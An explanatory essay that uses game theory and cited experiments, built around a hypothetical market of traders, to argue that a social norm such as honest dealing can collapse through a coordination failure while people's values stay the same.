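# Moral decline as a coordination failure rather than a change of values

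## What does it mean to lose a norm without a change of values?

A social norm is an informal rule, such as dealing honestly, queueing or returning favours, that people prefer to follow if they expect enough others to follow it and to think that people should. People may stop following a norm only because they no longer expect others to follow it, even though they care about it as much as before. Philosophers and economists have described this possibility using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Observers often conclude instead that people have stopped caring about the norm. This kind of decline is a coordination failure, in which a group is in one stable pattern of behaviour although everyone would prefer another that is available with the same preferences and circumstances.

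In a hypothetical market, traders exchange flour, oil and salt, each weighing out their own goods. For years everyone gives full weight. Any trader could gain by giving slightly less, but they dislike cheating people who deal honestly with them. Then a rumour spreads that short weight has become common. Traders who believe it start giving short weight too, so that they aren't the only ones losing out. Their partners notice that the goods are underweight and come to believe the rumour as well. Eventually everyone cheats. Every trader still prefers the old market and would give full weight if the others did, but no trader can restore it alone.

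The traders' empirical expectations, their beliefs about what others do, have changed here. Their values have not, if a value is what a person prefers or thinks right regardless of any expectation about others. Traders may also hold normative expectations, which are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. The honest market and the cheating market are both equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change their behaviour. Each trader has a threshold, the share of others who must deal honestly before that trader will too.

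### Bicchieri's account of a social norm

In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) built these two kinds of expectation into a formal definition. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough of its members know the rule, know which situations it applies to, and have a conditional preference for conforming to it. They prefer to conform provided they believe that enough others conform and that enough others expect them to. Some people need nothing more, because they find the expectation reasonable. Others must also believe that those who hold the expectation may punish or reward them.

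Under this definition, a norm exists while enough people have the conditional preference, but people follow it only while enough of them also believe that the conditions hold. A society can therefore lose a norm without a change of values, in the sense that the norm still exists but people no longer follow it. The cheating traders are still conditional followers in Bicchieri's terms, because they prefer to give honest weight if they believe the conditions hold.

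A trader who cheats when others cheat may still have valued honesty. Bicchieri imagines asking a habitual truth-teller whether they would go on telling the truth in a world of systematic liars. The truth-teller may find, perhaps with surprise, that they would not. Their sincerity was real, but it depended on reciprocity. Moral rules differ in that they demand, at least in principle, an unconditional commitment, so a person has no reason to kill just because others do. The economist Jean-Philippe Platteau (2000), in *Order, the Rule of Law and Moral Norms*, doubts that practical honesty is often unconditional, because honest people lose too much when they are constantly cheated. He distinguishes the disposition to reciprocate from trust that others share it. A person may acquire both through upbringing, and can lose the trust while keeping the disposition.

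In experiments, some people show conditional preferences of this kind. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, told online participants to wait at a simulated red light while their money shrank. Nobody watched, and jumping the light hurt nobody. When the researchers asked 159 people what they would do at each level of compliance by others, 20% would always wait, 34% never would, and 31% would wait only above some threshold. The rest showed no steady pattern. In a further experiment, 55% of those who saw six others jump the light still waited, compared with 77% of those who saw no one. Desmet and Engel (2021), in *People are conditional rule followers*, also found that compliance rose when participants learned that many others complied, but it did not fall when they learned that few did. These rules were arbitrary and served no joint purpose, so the percentages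 are weak evidence about honest trade, but they make it unlikely that a whole population would drop a rule merely because others had.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes an experiment closer to the traders' case. Bicchieri and Erte Xiao told people dividing money with a passive recipient what earlier participants had done, what those participants thought was right, or both. When the two messages conflicted, only the message about what others had done affected how much people gave. Expectations about what others will do can apparently undermine a norm even when people know that others still endorse it.

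### How a norm gives a dilemma two equilibria

If only goods count, the traders face a social dilemma. Each gains by cheating, whatever the partner does, but both do better if both are honest than if both cheat. The third column below uses the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma, Bicchieri's standard example. The last column subtracts 1.5 when a trader cheats an honest partner, to account for the discomfort or loss of regard that comes with it.

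| Trader gives | Partner gives | Trader's payoff in goods | Trader's payoff with the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| full weight | full weight | 3 | 3 |
| full weight | short weight | 0 | 0 |
| short weight | full weight | 4 | 2.5 |
| short weight | short weight | 1 | 1 |

With the norm, full weight is the best reply to full weight (3 against 2.5), and short weight is still the best reply to short weight (1 against 0). The dilemma has become a coordination game, which has at least two equilibria in which each person wants to match what the other does. Platteau describes the same change, in which moral norms that penalise exploiting a partner's goodwill turn a prisoner's dilemma into what economists call an assurance game. Bicchieri's own version assumes a stronger reluctance to cheat honest people, so that a norm follower would rather be in a market where everyone cheats than cheat someone honest.

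Which equilibrium the traders reach depends on what they expect. Let *p* be a trader's estimate of the chance that the next partner is honest. Giving full weight then brings 3*p* on average, and giving short weight brings 2.5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 1.5*p*. Full weight is better only if *p* exceeds a threshold of two-thirds. If every trader has the same reluctance, beliefs above this threshold lead towards honest trade, and that range of beliefs is called its basin of attraction. If the reluctance is *k* instead of 1.5, the threshold is 1/*k*. When *k* is 1 or less, honesty is never the better choice, whatever the trader expects.

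Honest trade is payoff-dominant, meaning that everyone gets more from it than from the equilibrium in which everyone cheats. Cheating is risk-dominant here, meaning that it is the better choice for a trader who has no idea what others will do. If others are equally likely to be honest or to cheat, cheating earns 1.75 on average and honesty earns 1.5.

An early forerunner of this view is David Lewis's 1969 account of conventions, such as driving on one side of the road, as equilibria of coordination games. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), extended the game-theoretic treatment to norms that get people out of prisoner's dilemmas. Piper (1988), in *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit's The Emergence of Norms*, objected that such a norm dissolves the dilemma without solving it, since purely self-interested people have no way out and people with other motives were never in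 a dilemma. This is a fair objection about how norms originate, but an account of how they are lost can accept it, because it starts with people who already have motives other than self-interest. Such an account still needs separate evidence that people have those motives, and if people lose them, their values have changed.

### Four explanations of an apparent decline

Suppose a visitor returns after twenty years and reports that the traders have become dishonest. Four explanations are possible, and each has different implications for what people believe, what they privately want and how the change might reverse.

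| Explanation | Beliefs about others' conduct | Private wishes | What would reverse the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination failure | Pessimistic, and correct | Each would keep the norm if enough others did | A shared change of expectations |
| Changed values | May lag behind the change, then catch up | Many would break the norm even among people who kept it | A further change of values |
| Changed circumstances | Adjust to the new conduct | Values as before, but the norm now costs too much | Restored payoffs, enforcement or membership, and perhaps expectations too |
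| No decline | Pessimistic, and wrong | As before | Nothing to reverse but the mistake |

In a coordination failure, only *p*, the share of partners the traders expect to be honest, has changed. They used to expect nine honest partners in ten and now expect few or none. They are as reluctant to cheat as before, and the gains from trade are the same, so nobody needs to persuade them that honesty is good.

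If values have changed, *k* has fallen. With *k* at 0.5, traders cheat even a partner they know to be honest. They may still say they would prefer an honest market to a dishonest one, since 3 is more than 1, and people in any social dilemma can say the same. Regret for the old days is therefore weak evidence of a coordination failure, and surveys that record only regret cannot distinguish a coordination failure from a change of values. The relevant evidence is whether people would want to give full weight if the others did.

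Circumstances can change through payoffs, enforcement or the membership of the group. If strangers who never return replace regular partners, a cheat may shave off much more and gain 6 instead of 4. Cheating an honest partner then yields a higher payoff than dealing fairly with one, even after the deduction of 1.5. Membership changes in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where a large band of thieves moves into an honest community. The original members eventually stop expecting honesty and find no reason to be honest themselves. If four in ten traders now cheat whatever happens, *p* cannot rise above 0.6, and the honest equilibrium is gone although no original member has changed their values.

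The fourth explanation is that the traders cheat no more than before. Better scales may have exposed old habits, or the visitor may remember the past too kindly. But traders who believe a false report of decline may respond by cheating more, as the rumour in the market shows, and so cause a real decline.

These explanations can also combine. If the gain from cheating an honest partner rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, the threshold rises from two-thirds to four-fifths. Traders who expect three in four partners to be honest then start to cheat, although honest trade would still sustain itself if they returned to it. Changed circumstances set off the loss, and a coordination failure prolongs it. The same is true if the thieves leave town and everyone keeps cheating. This is an example of hysteresis, in which behaviour does not return to what it was after the cause of the change has gone.

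The coordination account therefore applies only if the lost norm is still an equilibrium under people's current preferences and circumstances. Suppose that the traders' own reluctance to cheat was only ever worth 0.5 and that a market inspector's fines supplied the rest of the deterrent. When the town dismisses the inspector, honesty stops being an equilibrium, and the traders are back in a social dilemma that mutual reassurance cannot resolve. If the traders instead once shunned cheats themselves, and stopped because each expected the others to keep dealing with cheats, the shunning was part of the old equilibrium. That equilibrium still counts as available provided that traders would resume shunning cheats if others did.

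### Pluralistic ignorance and preference falsification

Traders in the cheating market are right about one another's conduct but may be quite wrong about one another's values. Pluralistic ignorance is when most people privately hold a view and wrongly believe that most others do not. Bicchieri cites a survey of Oregon landlords from the early 1970s in which all of those interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would.

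One source of such errors is preference falsification, a term the economist Timur Kuran uses in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). People falsify their preferences when the position they convey to others (their public preference) differs from the one they would take in a secret ballot (their private preference). In Kuran's model, people weigh the rewards and penalties of a public stand against the discomfort of betraying their own view. He uses the model to explain how a widely hated government can look secure because its opponents keep quiet, then lose its public support after a minor shock, without any change in private preferences. A CIA study in September 1977 judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before the monarchy fell.

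Unlike Kuran's citizens, who privately disliked the order they abandoned, the traders liked theirs. People can hide either attitude by falsifying their preferences. Traders who boast of sharp practice to avoid looking naive give their neighbours reason to think that nobody minds it, and the normative expectation then disappears, as the empirical one did.

A coordination failure can occur without pluralistic ignorance, however. Even if the traders' preference for honest trade were common knowledge, so that everyone knew it, knew that everyone knew it, and so on, each could still expect the others to play safe. As Bicchieri points out, common knowledge of the game and of the players' rationality does not usually determine which equilibrium they will choose. Revealing what people privately think may therefore not be enough to restore the norm.

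### What makes a lost norm "better"

Here, a norm is better than the pattern that replaced it if everyone, or nearly everyone, prefers it according to their own values. The test does not depend on tradition or an outsider's moral judgement. "Nearly" allows for exceptions such as the habitual cheat who does best in a market of honest people. "Everyone" means all the people the norm affects. Traders who agree to keep prices high may each prefer that norm to competition, but their customers do not. In *Where Do Norms Come From?*, Sunstein (2016) credits Ullmann-Margalit with noticing that the law is sometimes right to keep people in a prisoner's dilemma, and gives antitrust law as the example.

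Many norms do not meet this standard. Ullmann-Margalit described norms of partiality, which stabilise an unequal arrangement for the benefit of those it already favours, and counted norms of property and inheritance among them. Deference to people of higher rank is plausibly another. When such a norm collapses, those it favoured may sincerely experience a moral decline, while those who had to defer gain. The two groups want different equilibria, so the loss is not strictly a coordination failure, whether or not it is just.

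It is hard to find out what people themselves prefer. Sunstein argues that norms of partiality owe a lot to preference falsification, where people misstate what they want, and to adaptive preferences, where people come to want what they can get. Someone at the bottom of an unequal order may praise it because criticizing it is risky, or because they have come to want it. Apparent unanimity behind an old norm is therefore poor evidence that it served everyone.

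## Why would people abandon a norm that all of them prefer?

People can abandon a norm they all prefer because anyone who turns out to be keeping it alone is worse off for it. Game theorists call this problem equilibrium selection, the question of which equilibrium players will end up in when a game has several. The simplest game that raises it is the stag hunt, named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch rabbits alone.

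The traders who exchange flour, oil and salt might face such a game at night. Two neighbours have a custom of guarding both their stalls together, one at each end. If both stand guard, thieves stay away and each trader gets 4. A trader who takes the goods home and locks them up gets 3 whatever the neighbour does, because the locks stop most thieves but carrying everything home is a nuisance. A trader who stands guard alone loses both sleep and goods, and gets 0. These payoffs include everything the traders care about.

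| Trader's choice | Payoff if the neighbour keeps the watch | Payoff if the neighbour abandons it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the watch | 4 | 0 |
| Abandon it | 3 | 3 |

Let *p* be a trader's estimate of the chance that the neighbour will turn out. Keeping the watch is worth 4*p* on average and abandoning it is worth 3, so the trader keeps it only if *p* is at least 0.75. Both patterns are equilibria because a trader who switches alone does worse, dropping from 4 to 3 if both were keeping the watch and from 3 to 0 if both were staying at home. Keeping the watch is payoff-dominant because it gives both traders 4 instead of 3. Abandoning it is risk-dominant because a trader who thinks the neighbour is as likely to turn out as not expects 2 from going out and 3 from staying at home.

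Suppose the locks used to be poor, and staying at home was worth only 1. A trader then needed to be only 25% sure of the neighbour, and keeping the watch was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Better locks raise the safe payoff to 3. Every trader still ranks watching together best and watching alone worst, and the joint watch is still worth 4. But a trader now needs to be 75% sure of the neighbour, so one who is 60% sure, and would have gone out before, stays at home. With better locks, a loss of confidence that would once have been harmless can end the norm.

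A norm is even more fragile when it depends on everyone. Suppose ten traders guard the market and a single gap lets the thieves in, so keeping the watch is worth 4 only when all nine others turn out. If a trader thinks each of the others will turn out independently with probability *p*, the chance of a full watch is *p*⁹, which reaches 0.75 only when *p* is about 0.97. A trader who is 90% sure of each colleague is only 39% sure of all nine, and stays at home. Even with the poor locks, each trader would have to be about 86% sure of every other. Few norms are this demanding; a queue, for example, survives the occasional queue-jumper. If the traders expect all the others to respond alike to the same news, being 75% sure of the whole group is enough.

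### Why theories of selection often favour the safe choice

We would naturally expect people to choose the equilibrium they all prefer. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, points out that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave this principle, called payoff dominance, first priority in their general theory of equilibrium selection. Under this principle, the two neighbours keep the watch whenever the safe payoff is below 4. The principle assumes that if everyone can see which equilibrium is best for all, each will trust the others to act on it.

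Harsanyi and Selten also defined risk dominance, which favours staying at home when the safe payoff is 3. Later theorists derived the risk-dominant equilibrium from two sets of assumptions, one in which players reason a lot and one in which they reason very little.

In a global game, each player observes the payoffs separately, with a slight error. For games with two players and two actions, van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved that as the error shrinks towards zero, players who keep ruling out choices that cannot be best are left with the risk-dominant one. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare shows the argument with two partners who each decide whether to invest, and the same argument applies to the watch.

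Suppose each trader tests a lock and gets a reading of the safe payoff that may be a little too high or too low. Anyone with a reading above 4 stays in, even if the neighbour is certain to go out. Anyone with a reading below 0 goes out, even alone. A trader with a reading of exactly 4 thinks the neighbour's is as likely to be higher as lower. There is then at least an even chance that the neighbour stays in, so going out is worth at most 2, and this trader stays in too. So does anyone whose reading is slightly lower. Both traders can work this out, so the cutoff above which everyone stays in falls below 4, and the same reasoning applies again at the new cutoff. It stops falling at 2, where an even chance of getting 4 is worth as much as staying in. Similar reasoning raises the cutoff below which everyone goes out from 0 to 2.

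If the true safe payoff is 3, both traders therefore stay at home, even though each is almost certain that the payoff is close to 3 and that both would do better on watch. A trader with a reading of 3 has to allow for a neighbour who read 3.1, who in turn has to allow for one who read 3.2, and so on up to 4. With ten traders, the line falls much further. A trader on the line has a one in ten chance of having the highest reading, and the other nine all turn out only in that case. Keeping the watch therefore has an expected payoff of 0.4, and any safe payoff above that ends it.

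This argument holds only if people reason through many steps and trust others to do the same, the extreme payoffs are possible, and the readings are private. If an official tests the locks in front of the whole market and announces a safe payoff of 3, the payoff becomes common knowledge, the chain of doubts never starts, and both equilibria are possible again.

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) drops the assumption of sophisticated reasoning, as does a paper H. Peyton Young published the same year. In models of this kind, members of a population play the game repeatedly. They usually choose whatever would have done best against recent behaviour, but occasionally do something else by mistake or as an experiment. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the population spends there stays above zero as these deviations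 become vanishingly rare.

Suppose each of 100 traders chooses the best reply to what the other 99 did the night before. If nobody makes mistakes, a market that starts with a watch always keeps it, and one that starts without a watch never gains one. If traders sometimes make mistakes, 25 may happen to stay at home on the same night. Those who stood guard then see fewer than 75% of the others on duty, and within two nights nobody is on guard. Restoring the watch takes 76 mistakes in one night. When mistakes are rare, 76 at once is vastly less likely than 25 at once, so over a long enough period the market spends nearly all its time without a watch.

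The period may have to be very long. If each trader errs on one night in twenty, 25 or more will err together about once in 55 billion nights. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) credits Glenn Ellison with pointing out how long such waits can be, and adds that they are shorter if the population can move between equilibria in small steps. So random error alone is a poor explanation when a large population, whose members all deal with one another, declines within one generation. Something has to shift many people's expectations at once, as the rumour about short weight did.

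Another difficulty is that these models assume people err equally often in either equilibrium. In *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, Bergin and Lipman (1996) asked why people who already earn the highest possible payoff would experiment as often as people stuck in the worse equilibrium, who might hope to escape it. In their example, the better equilibrium has the smaller basin of attraction, about 40% of the possible states. If people deviate at a rate *ε* in the larger basin and *ε* to the power *a* in the smaller one, the long-run prediction switches from the worse equilibrium to the better one once *a* exceeds about 1.5.

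For the watch, where the basins are roughly 25% and 75%, *a* has to exceed about 3. If one trader in ten experiments when there is no watch, the desertion rate when there is one must be below one in a thousand. Making desertion rarer by a constant factor is not enough, because the difference in the number of mistakes outweighs any such factor as mistakes become rare. Bergin and Lipman proved more generally that, with suitably chosen error rates, a model of this kind can select any equilibrium that is stable without errors. They did not claim to know the right rates, and equal rates are defensible if mistakes are pure noise. *Building Stable Conventions* reports that with equal rates the risk-dominant convention is stochastically stable whatever network people interact in, so the prediction depends much more on how people err than on whom they meet.

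### What happens when people play such games for money

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) describes an experiment in which everyone's earnings depended on the group's least willing member. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each round, a student received 60 cents plus 20 cents for every unit of the lowest effort in the group, and paid 10 cents for every unit of their own. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while another chose 1 earned only $0.10. Any effort level was an equilibrium if everyone chose it. After each round, the students normally learned only the group's lowest effort.

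According to Crawford's account, the students' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% had reached the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, which removed the risk of choosing 7. 84% chose it immediately, and 96% had done so by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% fell back to the lowest effort within five rounds. The students evidently understood that high effort was best for all of them, but gave it up when they could no longer count on everyone else.

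The return of the cost is the part of the experiment that most resembles the loss of a norm, because nearly everyone had just been choosing 7 and all would have gained by continuing. The parallel is imperfect because these same people had watched high effort fail a few rounds earlier. The early evidence was also thin. Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote (2004) count only seven independent observations behind the original conclusion that groups are extremely unlikely to reach the best equilibrium. However, Crawford mentions similar results from other laboratories. Later experimenters did find ways to lead groups back to higher effort.

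Pairs behaved differently with the same payoffs. When the same two people played together throughout, 90% of pairs reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, choices showed no clear trend. A simplified calculation, in which each person chooses only between 7 and 1, helps explain how pairs differ from larger groups. The higher effort is worth choosing if the chance that everyone else chooses 7 is at least one half. In a pair, that means being 50% sure that one partner will choose 7, so neither choice is risk-dominant. In a group of fifteen, it means being about 95% sure of each of the other fourteen people. Fixed partners have a further advantage because each can hope to influence the other's next choice.

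The groups may have collapsed mainly because one person could spoil the result for everyone. In a related experiment by the same team, payoffs depended on the group's median effort, so a single low choice did little harm. Those groups, most of which had nine members, almost always settled at the median of their first round and showed no general tendency to move towards the safest equilibrium.

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled eight earlier experiments on the two-person stag hunt, with 970 participants who changed partners and could not communicate. Some of the games match the night watch except in the scale of the payoffs, so we can see what happens as the safe payoff rises.

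| Safe payoff, where a joint watch pays 4 | Belief needed to keep the watch | Participants | Kept it in round 1 | Kept it in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 33% | 10 | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 90 | 69% | 90% |
| 2.75 | 69% | 90 | 73% | 53% |
| 3 | 75% | 110 | 60% | 56% |
| 3.2 | 80% | 80 | 41% | 13% |

With a safe payoff of 3, more than half were still choosing the riskier action in round 8, although it was not risk-dominant. With a slightly higher safe payoff of 3.2, the share fell to 13%. This comparison is rough because the experiments also differed in other ways, such as how often the same two people met. In a new experiment, Dal Bó and colleagues had students play sixteen such games side by side for fifteen rounds. In one game where the cooperative action was risk-dominant, cooperation rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another. Risk dominance was therefore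 neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority to cooperate. Cooperation became more common as its basin of attraction grew, so a norm's margin of safety matters even where no theory can predict which equilibrium a particular group will reach.

Paying participants in lottery tickets, a method designed to make people indifferent to risk, changed their behaviour little. Those who played safe apparently did so because they doubted one another rather than because they disliked gambling. The participants were strangers in a laboratory with no long-standing norm to lose, so these rates cannot show how often established communities abandon one.

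### Which values would protect a group?

Kindness alone may not protect a community from this kind of failure. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, compared two ways of being less selfish. An altruist gives some weight, from 0 to 1, to the material payoffs of others. A moralist, as they define the term, gives some weight to what their own material payoff would be if others acted the same way. This second motive is a version of Immanuel Kant's idea that one should act as one could want everybody to act. They showed that in coordination games where everyone gains from acting alike, a strong enough moral motive eliminates the worse equilibrium, but altruism does not, however strong it is.

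The night watch shows why, if its numbers now stand for material payoffs only. If the neighbour stays at home, an altruist gets 0 by going out and 3 by staying in, while the neighbour gets 3 either way. Going out helps nobody, so even a trader who cares about the neighbour as much as about themselves stays in. A moralist with weight *κ* values staying in at 3, whether or not the neighbour does the same. Going out yields 0 if the neighbour stays in but would yield 4 if the neighbour went out too, so the moralist values it at 4*κ*. If *κ* exceeds 0.75, the moralist goes out whatever the neighbour does, and universal abandonment is no longer an equilibrium.

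Altruism still helps people keep a norm they already follow. An altruist takes into account that a neighbour left alone on watch loses 4, and so needs less confidence that the neighbour will turn out before doing the same. The next table applies Alger and Weibull's definitions to the watch and gives the lowest *p* at which each kind of trader would keep it.

| Weight on the motive | Belief an altruist needs | Belief a moralist needs |
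|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 43% | 0% |
| 1 | 37.5% | none |

Neither motive works well when ten traders must all turn out. Each of the nine others has to be on guard, or the moralist has to imagine that they are, so the moral weight needed to eliminate the bad equilibrium rises from 0.75 to about 0.97. Few people are likely to be so strict. At a more ordinary weight of 0.5, a moralist would have to be about 94% sure that each colleague will turn out. An altruist with the same weight would have to be only about 80% sure, because deserting a full watch now hurts nine people.

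Morality can also spread through a mixed population if the better norm brings some benefit before everyone has adopted it. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, each person gains from every other person who follows the same norm, and the better norm is worth four times as much as the worse one. A purely self-interested person switches to the better norm once 20% of the others have. If a fifth of the population has a moral weight of at least 0.25, these people switch even if nobody else has, and everyone else follows. The night watch brings no benefit until everyone joins, so two strict moralists among ten traders would stand guard every night and still be robbed, and the other eight would have no reason to join them.

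Kindness can undermine cooperation between people who deal with each other repeatedly. Alger and Weibull considered a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 6 a round and mutual defection gives each 2, while a lone defector gets 10 and the victim 0. Selfish players who are patient enough can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect forever after a single betrayal. Altruists whose weight on the other's payoff lies between one quarter and two thirds cannot do so by this threat, however patient they are. They are still tempted to cheat, but they are unwilling to carry out the punishment, because defecting against a defector raises their own payoff by 2 and lowers the other player's by 8. A community that relies on shunning people who cheat could therefore lose its norm because its members had become more forgiving.

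Someone who gives enough moral weight to keeping the watch will keep it whatever they expect others to do. In Bicchieri's terms, that person follows a moral rule, and the watch is a social norm only for people whose weight is lower. Values can therefore weaken for years without visible effect. If the moral weight of two neighbours falls from 0.8 to 0.25, each goes from needing no confidence that the other will keep the watch to needing 67%. They will keep it as long as they have that much confidence. When a bad rumour ends the watch, the rumour will look like the whole cause, although it could not have ended the watch before their values changed.

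## How does a norm unravel, step by step?

The traders on the night watch all needed the same confidence in one another, so they kept or dropped the custom together. In most groups, though, some members tolerate far more bad behaviour than others before joining in. A norm can then unravel one person at a time, as each new violation pushes somebody else past their limit. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how to predict where such a chain stops. His main example was a riot, but he intended the model for any choice between two actions whose advantages and drawbacks depend on how many people choose each.

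### A hundred traders with a hundred thresholds

Suppose 100 traders each have a threshold for giving short weight, which is the number of others who must be cheating before they cheat too. (The earlier examples counted honest partners instead, which is equivalent.) One trader has a threshold of 0, another 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The trader with threshold 0 cheats whatever the others do, which is enough for the trader with threshold 1 to cheat too. Those two are enough for the trader with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 give short weight.

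If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the trader whose threshold is 1, the first trader still cheats, but nobody is willing to be the second, and the other 99 keep giving full weight. Granovetter's two crowds also differ by one person, yet he imagined newspapers reporting one riot as the work of a crowd of radicals and the other as the work of a lone troublemaker among solid citizens.

Let *F*(*x*) be the share of traders whose threshold is *x* or lower. If a share *r* cheats today, then *F*(*r*) will cheat tomorrow, and the process stops at the first point where *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25. If the curve is narrow, hardly anyone has a threshold low enough to start the process. As the curve widens, the final number of offenders rises slowly to about six. Once the standard deviation passes about 12.2, the number jumps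 to nearly 100. The bell-curve rows below apply his rule just on either side of that point.

| Thresholds of the 100 traders | Average threshold | Traders who end up cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 49.5 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 49.51 | 1 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 12 | 25 | about 4 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 13 | 25 | nearly 100 |

Traders with an average threshold of 49.5 can all end up cheating, while traders with an average of 25, who are much readier to follow a bad example, mostly stay honest. Anyone who used a survey of average scruples to predict which of the two markets would have more cheating would pick the wrong one.

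Chance also affects whether a norm unravels. If each market's 100 traders are a random sample from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, 37% of markets will contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody there will cheat. Another 14% will stop at a single cheat. More than half the markets therefore stay honest or nearly so, while others unravel, even though all the traders come from the same population.

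Real people are less mechanical than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let simulated people occasionally act before their threshold was reached, or fail to act after it was, with an average error rate of about 3%. They drew the thresholds for groups of 100 from a bell curve at Granovetter's critical point. Without errors, a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. With errors, all of them reached everyone within 25 steps, because someone always acted by mistake where the cascade would otherwise have stopped. Groups of ten remained hard to predict. So one scrupulous trader may keep a norm from unravelling in a village market, but in a large market a gap in the thresholds probably won't prevent it for long.

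### Changed values or changed expectations?

Changing a single threshold blurs the line between a coordination failure and a change of values. Suppose the market starts with the gap, so only one trader cheats. One of the two traders whose threshold is 2 then becomes very slightly less scrupulous, and that threshold falls to 1. The whole market collapses. A decline in one trader's values triggered the collapse, but the other 98 traders who started cheating had the same values as before.

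If the trader then repents and the threshold goes back to 2, everyone keeps cheating, because each trader can see 99 others doing so. The nearly honest market is an equilibrium again, and if the traders prefer it, they are now in a coordination failure. Before the trader repented they were not, strictly speaking, because any return to honesty would have unravelled in the same way. The same collapse can therefore be a change of values at first and a coordination failure later. The useful question is how much of the change in conduct would remain if the original values came back.

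People's thresholds do not show whether they prefer the honest market. Granovetter gives the example of delinquent boys whom the sociologist David Matza had interviewed. Most did not think it right to commit crimes, or even particularly want to, but a boy lost status if he held back once others had joined in. So their thresholds for stealing cars were low, even though they held norms against it.

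### Where thresholds come from

Granovetter took thresholds as given. Alger (2025), in *Norms and norm change*, derives them from material self-interest and three other motives. One is the Kantian concern of the moralists discussed earlier, who ask what would happen if everyone did the same. The other two are a dislike of sacrificing more than others do and a dislike of sacrificing less.

Suppose *N* people each decide whether to make a contribution that costs them *c* and brings every member of the group, including themselves, a benefit *B*. Let *α* be a person's dislike of sacrificing more than others, *β* the dislike of sacrificing less, and *γ* the weight of the Kantian concern. Someone who contributes when nobody else does loses *c* − *B* in material terms, feels the unequal sacrifice as a further loss of *αc*, and gains *γ*(*NB* − *c*) in moral satisfaction. As the share of others who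 contribute rises from 0 to 1, the case for contributing improves by (*α* + *β*)*c*. The person's threshold is the share at which gains and losses balance:

threshold = [(1 + *α*)*c* − *B* − *γ*(*NB* − *c*)] / [(*α* + *β*)*c*]

If the result is 0 or less, the person contributes regardless of what others do. If it is above 1, the person never contributes. Anyone in between is a conditional contributor.

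Suppose ten traders keep the market square clean, with *c* = 1 and *B* = 0.2. Everyone gains if all ten help, but nobody gains materially by helping alone. A trader with *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.6 and *γ* = 0.4 has a threshold of 82%, and so helps if at least eight of the nine others do. If all ten are like this, the custom survives one shirker. If *γ* falls to 0.3, the threshold rises to 91%. Each trader then needs all nine others to help, so a single shirker ends the custom. The threshold rises by exactly the same amount if *γ* stays at 0.4 and *B* drops from 0.2 to 0.18, so someone who can observe only thresholds can't tell a weaker conscience from a slightly less useful custom.

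Alger also applied the formula to 95 people whose preferences had been estimated in an earlier laboratory experiment. She fixed the cost at 1 and calculated how many would contribute as the benefit fell.

| Benefit to each person from one contribution | Contributors out of 95 |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 68 |
| 0.10 | 60 |
| 0.075 | 38 |
| 0.05 | 14 |

Even in the last row, each person would get back 4.75 for a cost of 1 if everyone contributed, so in the model contributing is still the right thing to do. Contributions collapse although nobody's preferences have changed. But this isn't a coordination failure, because there is only one equilibrium at each level of benefit, and raising the benefit again would bring the contributors back. Few of these 95 people were conditional contributors. Alger's model does have several equilibria with other mixtures of preferences, but whether a real group has such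 a mixture would have to be measured. The model also leaves out punishment, reputation and beliefs about what others approve of, all of which could make more people's behaviour conditional on what others do.

### Why cooperation decays in repeated games

The standard laboratory version of the market square is the public goods game. Each member of a small group receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally, so each member earns more by keeping their money, even though the group earns the most when everyone contributes. When people play repeatedly, contributions usually start at a moderate level and then fall.

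An obvious explanation is that people start out too optimistic about one another and then become discouraged. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) tested this in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* by measuring preferences and beliefs separately. In one experiment, they asked participants how much they would contribute for each amount others might contribute. In another, the same people played the game repeatedly and stated what they expected others to give. The researchers could then simulate how much people with these preferences would contribute under different assumptions about their beliefs.

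Fischbacher and Gächter concluded that contributions declined mainly because many people want to contribute somewhat less than others do. Suppose everyone contributes 80% of what they expect from the rest, and expects whatever they saw in the last round. If they start by expecting 10, they give 8, then 6.4, then about 5, and by the tenth round about 1. If they matched one another in full, contributions would stay at 10. Expectations fall throughout, but only because people's preference for giving less keeps lowering the contributions they see. Fischbacher and Gächter point out that a group can end in universal free riding even though most of its members are not selfish.

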